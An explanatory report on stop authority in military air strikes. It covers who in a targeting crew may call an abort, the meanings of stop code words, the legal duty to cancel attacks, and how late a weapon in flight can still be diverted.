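# Stop authority in military operations: how any crew member can halt an attack, and what automation changes

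## What stop authority is and who is in a targeting crew

Stop authority is the recognised power of a person or device to halt a military attack without first getting anyone's agreement. The holder uses it by giving a stop call, which is a fixed word or signal such as "abort", "cease fire" or "check firing". Armed forces commonly let more people stop an attack than start one, and in some arrangements every member of the crew can stop it.

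Before a drone fires one missile, a commander, a controller and a pilot must all agree, and usually a lawyer and a more senior officer have been consulted too. One person may be enough to stop it. The case for this imbalance rests on the consequences of two possible mistakes. A missed stop, meaning a wrong attack that nobody halts, kills people, and nobody can reverse it. A false stop, meaning a sound attack that somebody halts, usually only causes a delay, because the crew can begin again. But in *Cleared hot*, a US Air Force public affairs article on drone strikes, Thompson quotes a pilot who had killed fighters while they were engaging friendly troops 15 metres away. A needless "abort" then could have led to the troops' deaths.

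In this report, a targeting crew means everyone whose work contributes to one attack, wherever they are: the aircrew or gun crew, controller, analysts, lawyer and commander. The people who might speak up are therefore more numerous and more scattered than the word "crew" suggests. In a drone strike they may be on different continents, and they do not all see the same things or have the same people within earshot.

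### From finding the target to impact

Thompson's article dates from when the Air Force flew both the Predator and the larger Reaper. It gives the official account of how the procedure is meant to work. In a deliberate strike, staff at an air operations centre nominate the target, vet it and estimate the harm to bystanders before any crew takes it on. Most strikes by the wing Thompson describes were dynamic, meaning the target turned up while the aircraft was already flying.

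A drone's targeting crew starts with a pilot and a sensor operator in a ground control station, which may be thousands of kilometres from the aircraft. The pilot flies the aircraft and fires the weapon. The sensor operator, usually in the next seat, works the cameras and the laser that guides the missile. A third person, the mission intelligence coordinator, gathers information from other sources about the place and the people in view. AIN's *Remote Control Is How The British Fly the Armed Reaper UAV* described the British version of this station in 2014. The pilot and sensor operator shared 14 screens showing video, maps, satellite images and engine readings, and the coordinator had seven more at the far end. All three could talk directly to troops on the ground in Afghanistan. A supervisor in an operations room upstairs could reach commanders in Afghanistan and legal advisers at the air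 force's headquarters.

(British Reapers have since left service. According to the Royal Air Force's *Reaper MQ-9A*, its last Reaper squadron flew them until 2025. Crews for their successor, the Protector, train in the same three roles, as the Royal Air Force's *Aircrew training commences on Protector* reports.)

The pilot who fires may not have watched the target for long. Under the U.S. Air Force's Reaper manual, *MQ-9—Operations Procedures* (2023), the role of pilot in command can pass between pilots as they rotate through the cabin during a mission. The manual requires crews to change one seat at a time, so that somebody is always watching, and requires the outgoing crew member to tell the incoming one about anything unusual. British crews at the time of AIN's visit worked in the cabin for two hours at a stretch. If one pilot forms a doubt early in a long watch, the next pilot will know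 about it only if somebody passes it on.

Video analysts watch the same pictures from somewhere else. A former sensor operator told Coffee or Die Magazine that the analyst could direct the camera, asking the operator to zoom in, get a wider shot or follow a moped. In the Royal Air Force, according to Forces News' *The Reaper drone and the analyst behind the RAF's lethal unmanned aerial*, the analyst also describes the picture on the ground to the senior commander. Because analysts decide what to report, they strongly influence what everyone else believes they are seeing. But they may not be able to speak to the crew directly. In the American strike that Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* reconstructs, the analysts, known as screeners, typed their observations into a chat window and the mission coordinator read them aloud to the pilot and sensor operator, so a warning could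 be lost or changed along the way.

Once the crew believes it has a valid target, the pilot tells the controller, often called a JTAC (joint terminal attack controller). The controller is qualified to direct attacking aircraft and clears them to release weapons on behalf of the ground commander. Controllers sometimes work near the front line, but Brady, in *Putting the Enemy Back in CAS*, writes that in the campaign against Islamic State they sat hundreds of kilometres from the target and spoke to the aircraft by satellite radio, while the nearest friendly troops were 40 kilometres from the bombs. A controller at that distance cannot see the target himself and depends on cameras and on what other people tell him.

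The controller takes the request to the ground force commander, who must decide whether the target has been positively identified and whether the expected harm to civilians is acceptable. Positive identification means reasonable certainty, to the standard in force, that the object is a lawful target. A targeteer estimates the civilian harm, and a military lawyer, called a judge advocate in American usage, checks the plan against the law of armed conflict. The lawyer advises but does not decide. As a British legal adviser said in a Royal Air Force article, "Commanders and operators are responsible for their own actions". In Thompson's account, the ground commander then seeks approval from the first one-star general in his chain of command. The whole process can take a few minutes or several hours.

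If the answer is yes, the controller reads the pilot a standard attack briefing called a "9-line", and the pilot tells the sensor operator how they will deliver the weapon. The controller then gives clearance to release the weapon by saying "cleared hot". What he must see before giving clearance depends on the type of control. Under Type 1, as described in a U.S. Marine Corps training text, he must see both the attacking aircraft and the target for himself. Brady's distant strike used Type 2 control.

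After clearance, the pilot must still give consent, which is the separate decision to release the weapon. *Remote Battlefields, Real Wounds* states that both the pilot and the sensor operator must confirm the target during an engagement. The pilot squeezes the trigger, and the sensor operator keeps the laser on the target until the missile hits.

Thompson also explains that the controller can stop such a strike by saying "abort". The aircrew then does not release, and it must reset, wait until the conditions for the strike hold again, and get a fresh clearance. With a laser-guided missile, an abort may be possible even after launch. An abort puts the burden back on the people who want to fire, without settling whether the target was lawful. That makes it easier to justify letting someone call an abort when they have doubts but no proof. Thompson mentions only the controller making this call.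 Whether the sensor operator, the coordinator or an analyst could have done so depends on their force's written rules.

### Four powers that look alike

People who describe these arrangements often say that someone "has a veto" or "can say no". That can mean quite different things.

Stop authority is the power to halt an attack, including the parts that other people are ready and willing to carry out. It differs from authorising an attack, consenting to it or refusing to take part. Authorising an attack makes it permissible. The ground commander and the general above him hold this power, and the controller's clearance passes it on to the aircraft. Consenting adds the last necessary act, as the pilot does by pulling the trigger. A person who refuses to take part withdraws only their own hands or expertise from the attack.

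Refusing to fire and stopping an attack are easy to confuse because they can have the same effect. If the only pilot in the only aircraft will not fire, nothing happens. But if another crew can take over, the attack can still go ahead, as it did in a 2006 episode that Cole raised with Greg Bagwell, a former deputy commander of the Royal Air Force, in *Interview of Air Marshall Greg Bagwell*. Cole took the episode from the memoir of Matt Martin, an American mission commander. A British pilot flying a US Predator over Afghanistan "wavered" over a strike, apparently because of British rules of engagement. Martin sent an American crew to the control station to take over the controls. The strike went ahead and, by Martin's account, killed "four hostiles".

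Bagwell did not dispute the story. He thought it a little odd but not new in principle. If the British pilot had been in the cockpit of an American fighter, commanders would have pulled that aircraft out and sent another with an American crew. With a drone, they only had to replace the pilot. He said British crews on American aircraft worked under two "votes", because the United States decides what its aircraft may do and British rules still bind the crew. In *British share mission, US commander*, Alley describes a similar arrangement at Kandahar, where British Reaper crews answered both to their own national leadership and to an American squadron commander.

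A vote of that kind keeps a country from taking part in a strike that its own rules forbid, but it does not let the pilot stop the strike. Nothing in the story shows that the strike was wrong, and it may have been lawful under both countries' law and breached only the stricter British rules. But if the British pilot had seen a child in the picture, refusing would have taken the only person who had seen the child off the controls. A stop call would have required the replacement crew to hold fire too, until somebody had dealt with the reason for the call.

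Refusal is also less effective the further a person's role is from firing the weapon. The pilot can withhold consent, and the sensor operator can decline to hold the laser on the target. An analyst can decline to identify a man as a fighter, but the commander may rely on another source, and a lawyer can only advise against a strike. Analysts and lawyers therefore have the power to halt an attack only if someone expressly gives it to them.

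### The duty to cancel or suspend

International law requires forces to stop some attacks. The main rule is Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. An attack "shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The United States is not a party to the Protocol, but a 1976 US Air Force pamphlet already contained the same wording.

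The clause does not specify who must cancel the attack, whereas the one before it, on verifying targets and choosing weapons, addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Quéguiner (2006), a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, reads the broader wording as intentional in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*. In modern war, the people who carry out an attack are often not the people who planned it, and they may learn something the planners did not know. Quéguiner therefore finds in the clause a "special and personal obligation on all members of the armed forces". His example is an aircrew ordered to bomb a command centre. If they see a protective emblem such as a red cross on the building, they must suspend the attack, report what they have seen and ask for confirmation. If no confirmation comes, the attack stays suspended.

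The duty applies to planners too. On 14 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, planners began to doubt that a convoy under attack was military, because the Yugoslav army rarely moved in columns of that size. They suspended the operation for more than 20 minutes and sent a slower aircraft to look. Its crew reported military and civilian vehicles together, and NATO called off the remaining attacks. By then, NATO aircraft had bombed Kosovo Albanian refugees. Quéguiner thinks the planners acted properly once they had doubts, but that this does not excuse them for not doubting the target before the first wave.

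Some commentators object that the rule asks too much of people low in the chain of command. They argue that a tank driver or pilot in a large operation cannot weigh civilian harm against military advantage, because the advantage may depend on the whole plan. Destroying one bridge may look excessive to the driver who fires at it, when the aim is to deny the enemy every bridge on the river. Quéguiner accepts this difficulty but argues that the driver still may not simply trust the plan. If a crowd of fleeing civilians has taken shelter under the bridge, the driver knows something the planners probably did not, and must at least pause to let the civilians leave or ask for the order to be confirmed. This seems right, and it asks less of the driver than the objection supposes, because he only has to notice that the facts behind the planners' calculation have changed, not redo the calculation himself.

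Some governments have read the duty more narrowly. Switzerland at first accepted Article 57(2) only for commanders of battalions and larger units, and dropped that reservation in 2005. The United Kingdom declared on ratifying that the duty to cancel or suspend applied only to people with both the authority and the practical possibility to do so. Requiring practical possibility is common sense, but requiring authority is awkward because a state can then apply the duty to fewer people by giving fewer of them authority. A sensor operator who can see that the people in the crosshairs are civilians, and who can move the laser, can prevent the harm whatever authority the regulations attach to their rank.

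On either reading, the treaty leaves much for a stop rule to settle. It requires certain attacks to end, but it does not establish a stop call or require a pilot to obey an analyst. Its threshold is also fairly high, since something must have become "apparent", whereas a military can let its people stop an attack because they have a doubt.

### Two kinds of automation

Software can be used at either end of this process. A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets for people to decide on. A supervised weapon can select and engage targets itself while a person watches and can intervene.

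US policy counts supervised weapons as a type of autonomous weapon. A weapon is autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further operator input, according to the definition quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* contrasts this with a semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The same hardware can be either type, depending on what its owners allow it to do. The definitions may change, because in 2026 the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive that contains them.

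With a decision-support system, everyone in Thompson's strike can still take part, but the system may recommend the target instead of the crew finding it. A supervised weapon can fire without anyone consenting to each shot, so doing nothing no longer holds up the attack.

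## Writing the rule: who may stop, with what words, and what follows

A stop rule must specify who may call a stop, on what grounds, in what words and over which channel, what everyone else must do on hearing the call, and who may restart the attack. The American armed forces have set these terms separately for different weapons. Close air support (air attacks on an enemy near friendly troops) uses "abort", artillery crews use "check firing", and air defence crews use "cease fire" and "hold fire". Pilots in training have two more calls, "knock-it-off" and "terminate". The written procedure for these training calls is unusually full, but it deals mostly with flying safety and does not apply to real attacks.

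### Who may call

The broadest rule appears in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Close Air Support* (2014), a manual for all the American services. When an attacking pilot calls "in", meaning that the final run has begun, everyone else on the radio must keep quiet until the controller clears the weapon for release or aborts the attack. The manual makes one exception: "anyone can and should call an abort at any time they deem necessary". A later edition has replaced this one, so the wording may have changed.

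The sentence sets no minimum rank and requires no proof. The word "should" also makes the call close to a duty, so a person who has a serious doubt and keeps quiet falls short of the rule. Fighter Sweep, a website about military flying, describes the same practice from a pilot's perspective, saying that any participant can say "abort" three times to tell the attacking fighter to discontinue.

Far fewer people may clear an attack. Under *ATP-3.3.2.2* (2022), a NATO standard for controllers, even a forward observer may not. A forward observer is a soldier with the leading troops, trained to call for artillery fire, correct its aim and report what is happening. Under the American sentence, the same soldier could stop the aircraft. This makes sense because the two decisions require different knowledge. A person must know where the aircraft is, where every friendly unit is and what the weapon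 will do to clear a bomb safely, but someone who has only seen a bus pull up at the gate may know enough to stop it.

The sentence lets "anyone" call a stop, but it mostly helps people who can talk on the radio net that the controller shares with the aircraft, because it comes from a passage about discipline on that net. A video analyst who can only type into a chat room is allowed to call a stop but can't do so on the net. A rule for a targeting crew spread across different locations therefore needs to name each role and give each one a way to reach the person releasing the weapon.

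The US Air Force's *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2022), its manual for training flights, has a section on "knock-it-off" and "terminate" that covers the grounds for calling them, the replies and the restart, but not who may call them. It leaves that to other rules, briefings or habit. Habit may be enough in a fighter squadron, but in a crew whose members have never met, a junior analyst could easily take the omission to mean that only leaders may call a stop.

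### On what grounds

Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff manual, the controller has a duty as well as the power to abort an attack. The controller must abort if the aircraft is not lined up with the correct target, if friendly troops appear to be in danger, or if the aircrew's safety requires it.

The manual's abort list does not include civilians. A separate provision requires the controller to watch the target area for changes, such as civilians entering it, but their arrival does not trigger an automatic abort. The legal duty to cancel or suspend an attack applies regardless of what the manual lists, but a controller running through the list under pressure will be reminded of friendly troops and not of civilians. A new rule should therefore include civilians on the list.

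A list of grounds avoids argument when time is short, while an open ground such as "deem necessary" covers whatever the drafters did not foresee. The US Air Force training manual uses a list, though some of its entries are broad. Safety grounds for "knock-it-off" include bad weather, a malfunction that affects safe flight and an unexpected aircraft whose arrival endangers the mission. A pilot may also call it when a dangerous situation "is developing", before the danger has fully arrived.

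The most useful entry for a targeting crew is loss of situational awareness, meaning that someone no longer has a reliable picture of what is going on around them. It is the only safety ground that describes a problem with the caller's knowledge rather than with the situation itself. A pilot who has lost track of the other aircraft can stop everyone for that reason alone, without having to show that a collision is coming, even though there may well be no danger of one.

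A strike crew can similarly lose track of what is happening. A sensor operator follows a white pickup until it passes behind a building, then sees a white pickup on the other side and can't tell whether it is the same one. An analyst realises that the controller and the pilot may be talking about different compounds. Neither can show that the target is wrong, so neither can stop the attack under a rule that covers only known errors. If the rule names loss of awareness as a ground, they can stop it by saying that they have lost track, which is much easier to establish than an error.

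The Air Force wrote this provision to keep training flights safe, and it is not existing strike procedure. American forces have a related code word, "tumbleweed", which reports limited situational awareness and requests information but does not halt an attack. A confused crew member who uses it is relying on somebody to answer before the weapon leaves the aircraft. Under the 2014 sentence, the same person could call "abort", but would have to decide alone that the confusion was serious enough.

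In its 2022 revision, the Air Force removed "bingo fuel", the planned fuel level at which an aircraft needs to head home, from the conditions that require a "terminate" call. Every mandatory condition causes some unnecessary stops, and a pilot who is low on fuel can go home without ending the engagement for others.

### In what words

The definitions of the stop calls differ on points that can decide whether people live, though the calls sound interchangeable to an outsider. The Air Land Sea Application Center's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Multi-Service Brevity Codes* (2020) gives the definitions that the American services share. It is a dictionary of single words that replace longer radio messages, and it marks those whose meaning may differ in NATO's code and those NATO does not use.

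| Call | What it stops | Weapons already in flight | NATO code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abort | An attack, before weapons release | Outside the definition | No difference marked |
| Check firing | Direct or indirect fire, as an immediate pause | Not specified | Not a NATO word |
| Cease fire | All firing, while crews keep tracking | Missiles carry on to the target | No difference marked |
| Cease engagement | Air defence action against one named target | Missiles carry on to the target | Meaning may differ |
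| Hold fire | Firing on one named target, in an emergency | Crews destroy the missiles | Meaning may differ |
| Skip it | One unit's engagement of one track | Not specified | No difference marked |
| Knock-it-off | All manoeuvres and attacks, in training only | Not specified | No difference marked |
| Terminate | One local air-to-air engagement, in training only | Not specified | No difference marked |

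In this code, "hold fire" is a much stronger order than "cease fire", although it sounds milder in everyday English. If an air defence crew has launched at an aircraft and then learns that it is an airliner, "cease fire" prevents another launch but lets the first missile continue. Only "hold fire" also tells the crew to destroy the missile in flight, if the weapon allows that and enough time remains. A frightened operator who relies on the everyday meanings will say "cease fire" when "hold fire" is needed.

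The NATO column matters for mixed crews because American gunners know "check firing" as an immediate pause, but allies working from NATO's code will not find the term there. "Abort" does not have this problem, so it is safer for a coalition. A new rule would work better if it gave everybody a single word and attached the technical consequences to that word. The caller would then not need to know whether a weapon has been launched, which the people operating it can determine more easily.

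Calls also differ in how much they stop. In training, "knock-it-off" ends the whole scenario, whereas "terminate" ends one part of it. The narrower call disrupts fewer people but requires more information from the caller. Under the US Air Force manual, a pilot who transmits "terminate" must say where the engagement is, for example by naming the "south fight". A person who has seen children near a target but does not know which aircraft is attacking it can only use a call that stops everyone. That call should be available even though it will sometimes interrupt attacks that have nothing wrong with them.

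### In the clear or by code

The Joint Chiefs of Staff manual lets crews replace the plain "abort, abort, abort" with a coded version because the enemy also knows the plain call.

To set the abort code, the flight leader gives the controller a three-letter challenge when the aircraft check in, such as "Bravo Romeo Tango" in the manual's example. The controller looks up the challenge in an authentication document and writes down the matching reply, the letter D, without transmitting it. To stop the attack, the controller calls "abort Delta" three times. An enemy listening to the check-in hears the challenge but cannot find the reply without the document.

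If each flight brings its own abort code, a controller with several flights overhead must keep track of several letters just before bombs are released. The manual allows the controller to set one code for all of them, but classes this as nonstandard and requires the controller to announce it beforehand. Using a code also reveals it to anyone listening. After an abort over a channel that the crew knows or suspects to be compromised, the controller and aircrew must set up a new code.

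The larger drawback of requiring a code is that only people who know it can stop an attack, which conflicts with letting anyone do so. A soldier who sees a family come out of the target building may have a radio and know the word "abort", but not know that today's letter is D. Fighter Sweep advises that every fighter must know and agree on the code, which crews often find in the special instructions issued before a mission. That is good advice for the fighters, but it does little for the soldier or for an analyst who joined the video feed halfway through.

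The manual's paragraph on aborts does not specify what a pilot should do on hearing a plain "abort" when a code is in force. Obeying looks right in most cases. If the call is an enemy trick, the crew loses one pass and can check the caller's identity while the aircraft comes round again, but if the pilot ignores a genuine call, people the caller was trying to save may die. The case for obeying is weaker when troops are under fire and the enemy has already sent false calls on the same frequency. American crews say "gingerbread" when they suspect voice imitation. A rule could let the controller announce that condition and require coded aborts from then on, though some honest callers would be unable to stop an attack until the crew moved to a safe channel.

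Air Force exercise participants may practise radio deception, but paragraph 3.5.5 of the service's manual forbids them to use terms with safety implications, such as "knock-it-off", when they do. The manual also forbids jamming on designated safety frequencies. The ban on deceptive stop calls probably keeps pilots from learning to doubt them, since a pilot who had been tricked by a false call might hesitate over a real one. But a real enemy has no reason to respect the ban, so pilots trained under it get little practice with false stop calls, the problem that abort codes exist to solve.

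### Over which channel

Radio silence begins when an aircraft calls "in", which keeps the channel open for a stop call. The controller's net can become congested quickly, and an abort call made during someone else's weather report may reach no one. On training flights, anyone with an urgent message can begin it with "safety, safety", and everyone jamming that frequency must stop until the message has gone through.

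A stop call reaches only the people on its channel. When opposing sides in an exercise use separate frequencies, the US Air Force manual requires the controllers to be able to monitor and transmit on all of them simultaneously. They must pass every "knock-it-off" and "terminate" to all aircraft immediately. Operators on the ground who use lasers to imitate enemy threats must listen to the frequencies of the aircraft they are engaging and switch off on either call. Pilots can also call "dazzle off" to stop every laser at once.

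Drone crews need a relay of this kind more than fighter pilots do, because some of the people watching the target communicate only by text. The Air Land Sea Application Center applies its code words to chat as well as voice, so an analyst who types "abort" has used a valid term. Its guidance also warns that chat does not replace formal communications. A typed message may go unread because the recipient has left the keyboard or lost the connection. The recommended abbreviations include one for "away from keyboard" and a connection test, in which a user posts a full stop and waits for two in reply.

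A stop typed by an analyst needs a named person whose job is to say the same word aloud at once, without first judging whether the analyst is right. If that person can soften "abort" into "the analysts have some concerns", then that person, not the analyst, has stop authority.

### Who must obey, and how the caller knows

In radio communication, "roger" means only that the speaker has received the message. "Wilco" means that the speaker will comply, and "unable" means that the speaker cannot. A crew member who calls "abort" and hears "roger" therefore does not know whether the attack will stop.

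"Knock-it-off" requires a stricter reply. Under the training manual, all participating aircraft acknowledge in turn with their call signs, so a missing answer shows who may not have heard. In large exercises this would fill the radio with call signs, so the flight leaders answer on the main frequency and the other pilots answer within their own flights. All aircraft must stop manoeuvring tactically, separate their flight paths and go to a safe or agreed altitude.

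The manual is less strict about "terminate". A pilot normally signals it by rocking the aircraft's wings, or by radio at night or when other conditions prevent that. In a large scenario no roll call is required, but leaders must ensure the affected aircraft comply. Aircraft within five nautical miles must stop manoeuvring against the aircraft that ended the engagement. The Air Force uses this call only when flying safety is not at stake, which helps explain why it can accept a weaker check on compliance.

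In the Joint Chiefs of Staff manual's illustration of a close air support abort, the controller transmits the coded call and the aircraft abandons the pass. The illustration includes no spoken reply, but before an attack the manual requires the pilot to read back the target's elevation and location and any restrictions, and has the controller correct mistakes. A controller watching the aircraft can see it turn, but an analyst in another country may still see only the same house on the screen. If nobody answers, the analyst has to guess whether to call again. It makes sense for a pilot to turn away before talking, but a short "aborting", spoken once the weapon is safe and passed back to whoever made the call, would confirm that the attack had been stopped.

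### Who may restart

Even a stop that is easy to call achieves little if the person who wanted the attack can resume it a moment later. The training rules guard against this. After a "knock-it-off", participants must address the problem and then get verbal clearance from the flight leader, mission commander, exercise director or a representative before they resume. The manual gives "fight's on" as the call that restarts a scenario. Crews of aircraft carrying live air-to-air missiles must also check that the weapons are safe, and announce it, before each new set-up that follows either stop call.

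The rule is lighter for minor lapses. A pilot training in cloud who accidentally banks or pitches beyond the limits must terminate manoeuvring in that aircraft and recover, but may then continue without permission. The rules differ because that pilot knows what went wrong and can see that it is over, while after a "knock-it-off" the person who wants to resume may not know why somebody stopped.

In close air support, an aircraft needs a new clearance to attack after an abort. This is a real barrier, although the same controller may give both clearances. The passage on repeat attacks does not require the controller to find out what worried the person who called the abort, so a crew could comply with it fully and still bomb the target on the next pass without that concern being resolved.

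The position is less clear under what the US military calls Type 3 control. The controller says "cleared to engage", and while that clearance is in effect, aircraft may attack a target or set of targets repeatedly, within stated limits, without a separate clearance for each attack. The manual's passage on repeat attacks does not specify whether an abort ends the clearance. A pilot could reasonably think that the abort covered only one pass, while the person who called it thought that the whole attack was over. A written rule can easily fix this by stating that any stop call cancels every clearance then in force for that target.

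"Check firing" has the vaguest rule for resuming. Its definition notes that continuing "may require coordination", but not who coordinates or when. A better rule would borrow the two steps from "knock-it-off", in which somebody deals with the reason for the stop and a named person then gives permission aloud. The caller should get an answer before the attack resumes, but the rule should not require the caller's consent, because that would let one stubborn or mistaken analyst block a sound attack for good.

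### Clearance, orders and consent

Whether a pilot may decline a target that the controller has cleared depends on whether clearance is something like an order. The argument that it is starts with the ground commander's role. According to the U.S. Marine Corps training text, the ground commander at the lowest level is responsible for employing close air support unless a higher commander keeps that power. ALSSA, an American inter-service doctrine centre, describes controllers as the ground commander's direct representatives. The commander has chosen the target, knows the plan and may have soldiers who will die if the bomb does not arrive. A pilot who has been overhead for ten minutes knows much less about the battle.

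Joseph Chapa, a US Air Force officer who writes on the ethics of drone warfare, argues instead that clearance is not an order and that the pilot must consent to the release. The official dictionary of code words supports him. It defines "cleared" as meaning that a requested action is authorised, and "cleared hot" as permission to release a weapon. It also includes "engage", which can order someone to fire, but a note bars its use in close air support, which suggests that the controller's clearance is not meant as a command.

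The pilot and the controller normally share responsibility for an attack. A pilot quoted by the National Guard explained that the controller assumes some of it by identifying which weapons the aircraft has and how they can be used, but that in emergency close air support the pilot assumes "all the responsibility and risk". Since pilots carry part of the responsibility even in normal operations, they can fairly expect a say in whether to fire.

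The dispute mostly does not affect stop authority. Someone who thinks the ground commander's wishes bind the pilot can still accept that anyone may call "abort", because the commander has agreed to that rule in advance. The views differ after the abort, when the commander has heard the pilot's doubt, rejected it and given clearance again. On the order view, the pilot should then release unless the attack is plainly unlawful, while on the consent view the pilot may still decline, and the commander has to find another aircraft or plan. The consent view is the safer basis for a rule because it preserves the one check that works at the moment of release, and the commander can still make the case to a second crew.

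Countries in a coalition hold a similar power, known as a "red card", over their own forces. The holder can refuse a strike on a nation's behalf, usually because it would break that nation's rules. This is the formal version of the national "vote" that Bagwell described for British crews on American drones, and it has the same weakness, since allies with looser rules may carry out the strike anyway.

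Training flights follow a stricter principle. When units from different services or countries fly together and their guidance conflicts, the US Air Force manual requires them to apply the most restrictive version. Few coalitions at war would accept that for targets, since the most cautious member would then decide what all the others may attack. But they could agree that when a red card holder refuses because of a fact about the target, such as an unlisted school, every country should hold its attack until someone has checked that fact. The others could still go ahead if the refusal was based on national policy.

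### What a stop costs

An abort often disrupts other units as well as delaying the strike. A controller may have arranged for artillery to land a smoke marker 30 to 45 seconds before the bombs, or to suppress enemy air defences while the aircraft comes in. Infantry may have timed their advance to follow the explosion. Stopping the aircraft can waste the marker, expose the gunners and leave the infantry in the open, and the controller has to arrange the whole sequence again. Even a hesitation can waste the pass, because the aircraft must receive clearance while it is still in a position to release.

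An aircraft that halts its attack may also not get a second pass. The Joint Chiefs of Staff manual warns that strong enemy defences can prevent an aircraft from attacking repeatedly. In those conditions, for troops who are close to being overrun, halting an attack by mistake may be as deadly as failing to halt one that should be stopped. This is the best reason to resist a rule under which even slight doubt halts any attack.

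The case for restricting aborts is weaker when no troops are waiting for support. Brady complains that American forces imposed close air support procedures, designed to prevent friendly fire, on distant strikes that carried no such risk. He wants aircrews to have more freedom on those strikes, and he has a point about approvals that protect nobody. But stopping a distant strike also does less harm. It may let a convoy escape, which is a real loss, but it will not leave a platoon undefended. A sensible rule can drop some of the permissions Brady objects to and still let anyone call an abort.

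How much a doubt disrupts an attack also depends on what the doubtful person can say besides "abort". With "continue dry", a controller lets the aircraft fly the pass without permission to release, so the crew gets another look at the target and stays in position. "Skip it" takes one unit off one track. "Bittersweet" warns that an attack may be about to hit friendly or neutral people, but doesn't order anyone to stop. These calls save time when the speaker knows exactly what is wrong. They also let a nervous junior choose something more polite than "abort", which can go unanswered until after the bomb has landed. If a force keeps the milder calls, a warning like "bittersweet" should suspend the release until somebody replies.

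## How late a stop can still work

A crew member with full authority can make the right stop call and still be too late. The latest stop time is the last moment at which a stop call can prevent the harm. It comes well before impact because every step takes time. Somebody has to notice a warning sign, such as a child walking into view, and make the call. Somebody else may have to relay it to the people controlling the weapon. Those people have to act, and then the weapon has to respond.

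### Counting back from impact

In an invented example, a missile flies for 30 seconds, and its crew can steer it away from the target during the flight. An observer takes 4 seconds to notice a child and 2 to speak, a colleague takes 2 to relay the warning, and the sensor operator takes 3 to act. The missile then needs 8 seconds to move far enough away. These steps take 19 seconds, so the stop works only if the child appears in the first 11 seconds of the flight. If relaying the warning by text chat adds 10 seconds, the child must appear in the first second.

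| Step (illustrative figures) | Time needed | Seconds after launch, voice relay | Seconds after launch, chat relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child appears | – | 11 | 1 |
| Observer notices | 4 | 15 | 5 |
| Observer makes the call | 2 | 17 | 7 |
| Colleague relays it | 2 by voice, 12 by chat | 19 | 19 |
| Sensor operator acts | 3 | 22 | 22 |
| Missile moves clear | 8 | 30 | 30 |

In this example, the latest stop time, when the observer must begin the call, is 15 seconds after launch by voice and 5 seconds by chat. If the sensor operator spots the child and moves the laser at once, nobody needs to relay a call, and a child who appears as late as 15 seconds after launch can still be saved. Whoever controls the laser should therefore move it first and explain afterwards.

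The deadline is much earlier if nobody can divert the missile. The crew then has to stop the launch, so the child must appear at least 11 seconds before launch, or 41 seconds before impact. If the crew can divert the missile, the child can appear as late as 19 seconds before impact, however long the flight. A longer flight therefore makes a weapon that nobody can divert more dangerous to people who might wander in, and a planner who has to use one has a reason to fire from closer, if enemy defences allow it.

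Weapons used in close air support typically fly for less than 30 seconds, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff manual. Its sample radio scripts use 14 seconds for a missile fired from a helicopter and 24 for a bomb dropped by a jet. Peter Lee, an academic and former Royal Air Force chaplain, sat beside a British Reaper crew during a strike. In Forces News' *Inside The Secretive World Of The RAF's Reaper Drones*, he said that when the pilot called "rifle" to announce the launch, he knew the man on the screen had roughly 30 seconds to live. With a 14-second flight and the delays in the example, the warning sign must appear at least 5 seconds before launch for a stop to work, even though the crew can divert the missile in flight.

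A force that makes this calculation for its own crews should use slow times, not average ones. An observer who is looking at the wrong corner of the screen may need 10 seconds to notice the child instead of 4, which cuts the 11-second window to 5. Drone crews also see the target late, because the picture has to travel to them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff manual rates the communications delay as significant for unmanned aircraft but not significant for controllers on the ground or crews in the air. If the picture is two seconds old when it reaches the screen, the crew loses two more seconds, and its steering commands also take time to travel back.

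### Diverting a weapon in flight

A post-launch abort diverts or disables a weapon already in flight. A laser-guided missile homes in on the laser light reflected from its target. If the sensor operator moves the laser to an empty field, the missile turns towards the field. The warhead will probably still be live when the missile lands, so the crew needs to have chosen the field beforehand.

British Reaper crews planned for a possible last-minute abort on every target, according to Mason's review of Lee's book *Reaper Force*. In an abort, the sensor operator would guide the weapon to a safe area the crew had already picked.

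The Joint Chiefs of Staff manual is much more restrictive, and treats a post-launch abort as a last resort for rare cases. A ground commander who wants the option must authorise it before the attack and set conditions for the new impact point and for the ground between it and the target. The controller then gives the aircrew a specific abort point, or a direction and distance from the target, and describes the circumstances for using it. The aircrew reads this back, and the controller must say "post launch abort approved as briefed". Silence does not count as approval, nor does telling the crew where the abort point is. After this approval, the controller only has to say the aircraft's call sign and "abort" to order one.

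Anyone may call "abort" before release, but five seconds into the missile's flight the call may achieve nothing if nobody has approved a place to divert it. The manual forbids the crew to divert the missile without that approval, since it may hit other civilians or friendly troops. But the ban is hard to defend if the crew can see a child beside the target and an empty field next door. Approving an abort point before every attack that has a suitable one nearby would spare crews the choice between obeying the ban and protecting the child.

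The manual also tells crews not to present post-launch abort to decision-makers as a viable way to reduce civilian harm. This looks like good advice, because a commander who believes the crew can divert the missile may approve a strike he would otherwise refuse. The British practice does not necessarily conflict with this advice. Reaper crews may watch a target for hours or days, which gives them time to find a safe area, and they can plan an abort for every strike without counting on it. An aircrew helping soldiers under fire may have only a few minutes and friendly troops on several sides.

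Whether a crew can divert a weapon depends mainly on how the weapon finds its target:

- **Laser-guided missiles** are the best candidates. The manual names the Hellfire, which Reapers carry, as a missile suited to post-launch abort.
- **Laser-guided bombs** may not be suitable, even though they also follow a laser. The manual recommends against trying it with the Paveway II, a common laser-guided bomb, or with the GBU-54, which combines laser and satellite guidance.
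- **Satellite-guided and inertially guided weapons** fly to the coordinates that somebody entered before release, wherever the aircraft goes next. Unless the weapon has a data link that can give it new coordinates, the last chance to stop it is before release.
- **Unguided bombs, shells and bullets** give nobody any control after firing.

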